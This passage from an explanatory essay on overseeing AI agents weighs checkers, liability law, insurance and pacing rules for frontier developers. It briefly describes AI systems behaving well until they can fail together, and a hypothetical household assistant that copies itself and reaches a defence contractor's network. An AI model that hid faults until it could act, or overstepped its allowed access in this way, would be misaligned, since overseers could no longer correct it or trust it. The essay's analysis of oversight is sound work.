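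Simpler checks can be more independent. A rule that sends every message mentioning an injury to a person costs almost nothing to run, and there is no reason to expect it to make the same mistakes as a language model. It would miss complaints that customers phrase in unexpected ways, so it works best alongside an AI checker. Tests or a formal proof can confirm that software does certain things, regardless of the goals of the model that wrote it, but no similar check exists for next season's prices.

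Someone also has to measure how well the checker works. If it catches 80% of the bad cases, the errors that get through fall from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,500. To be 95% sure of seeing one, people would have to review about 7,500 cases, which would cost $30,000. Planting known errors would measure the catch rate more cheaply, but only for the kinds of error that the managers thought to plant. The research group EleutherAI has a rough model in which people depend on AI help to supervise the AI systems that build later ones. In that model, people can keep control lastingly or lose it, depending on quantities that are still very uncertain.

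### Sending the bill back to the firm

Approval, permissions and checkers all rely on a firm's wanting to use them. Liability law can change what it wants. If the retailer had to pay the $2,500 that each badly handled refund costs other people, the cost of leaving the agent unchecked would rise from $1.10 to $6.10 a case. The law would not need to specify a method, because the retailer could compare them itself:

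| Arrangement | Firm's cost with no liability | Firm's cost with full liability |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, unchecked | $1.10 | $6.10 |
| Agent, every case checked by a person who misses nothing | $4.30 | $4.30 |
| Agent, checked by an AI system that catches 80% | $0.56 | $1.56 |
| Agent, checked by an AI system that catches 10% | $1.12 | $5.62 |

Without liability, the retailer saves only $0.56 a case by having a good AI checker instead of a bad one. With liability, it saves $4.06, so it has a much stronger reason to find out which kind it has bought. If only the human check were available, the retailer would use it only if it had to pay at least 64% of outsiders' losses, so partial liability might achieve nothing. If half the victims never made a claim, for example, the retailer would still leave the agent unchecked.

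Courts have so far shown little sympathy for firms that blame their software. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ruled against Air Canada, whose website chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. This small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would also apply to an AI agent that handles refunds. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let a discrimination case go ahead against Workday, which makes software for screening job applicants, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not decide whether Workday was liable. If the theory succeeds, the company that sells an AI system could be liable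 as well as the one that uses it.

Victims have to know whom to sue. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that copies itself seventeen times to improve an internet connection and works with agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one authorised the connection. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law must first be able to connect every action by an AI system to a person or firm, much as banks must know who their customers are.

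They don't think this will be enough, because competent agents will sometimes do harm that no owner could reasonably have prevented. They therefore propose an "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and AI systems would run. The corporation could hold property and lose it in court, so the systems running it would have a reason to obey the law. This assumes that the systems respond sensibly to the threat of losing money. The proposal would also give AI systems property of their own, which would worry anyone who expects them to accumulate resources and influence.

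The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation for some harms caused by AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses, so a customer who never got a refund or a pottery with cancelled orders would have to rely on other laws. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have helped with some of these claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

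Insurance could turn the distant risk of a lawsuit into a yearly bill. If insurers charged more for unchecked agents, firms would have a reason to check them before anything went wrong. But the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought permission from US regulators to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Other insurers do cover some AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by underperforming AI.

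Insurers struggle with correlated failures. They can cover one retailer's losses from the premiums of a thousand others, but not if all of them rent the same model and it fails them in the same week. In the extreme case, the losses would be more than anyone could pay, and a firm can lose no more than it owns. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse, so that they pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts would have to estimate how close each accident came to catastrophe, and the proposal works only if smaller accidents happen first. There would be very few of these in Christiano's scenario, where AI systems behave perfectly until they can all fail together.

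### Slowing the developers down

Some AI developers now want rules that would bind both them and their competitors. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead, as in the race model, while a rule that binds every company removes much of the reward for cutting corners.

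Dario Amodei gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His plan would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, and would let the government block risky training. It would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. METR measured AI time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, and at that rate the wait would be shorter than one doubling. The wait could give evaluators time to find faults that appear quickly, such as attacks on outsiders during tests, but not faults that take a year of ordinary use to appear.

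The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would turn several of these ideas into law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), the government could place evaluators inside AI companies, block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. For some harms, this would come close to charging the retailer's $2,500 to the company that made the agent. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start. Time horizons would double five times in that period if they kept growing at the recent rate.

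David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). The worry is that large companies write rules that only they can afford to follow. If testing costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.2% of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion and 20% from one that earns $100 million. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers or paying for the tests. The accusation fits the compulsory wait less well, because the wait would fall first on whichever company had the strongest model and give its rivals time to catch up. A company can also propose a good rule for selfish reasons, so it is better to judge the rule by its likely effects than by the company's motives.

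None of these proposals would do much about the retailer's refunds, since the models that firms already use would remain available. An American law would not directly bind developers in China, which is one reason the employees asked for an international effort in their letter. Like the two retailers, countries would need a way to check that others were keeping to an agreement.

Limiting delegation can also hurt people, since a rule that required a person to make every decision would do harm wherever the person was worse at it than the AI system. The refund figures are based on clerks never mishandling a dangerous complaint. If clerks got 1 case in 250 wrong and the agent got 1 in 500 wrong, going back to clerks would raise the total cost from $6.10 to $17.60 a case and harm twice as many customers.

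In Sytsma's median simulation, delaying self-multiplying agents costs the whole economy roughly 5% of a year's GDP per month. If Amodei's wait of two to three months delayed them by its full length, it would cost 10% to 15% of a year's GDP each time. That is an upper bound, because Sytsma assumes that every agent does what people want. If a catastrophe would cost ten years of GDP, a wait would pay for itself by lowering the chance of one by 1 to 1.5 percentage points. People who put the whole risk at 0.1% will find that absurd, because no wait could lower it that much, while those who put it at 10% may think 90 days well worth it. Both would need to know how often two or three months of testing finds a fault that would otherwise have gone into use.
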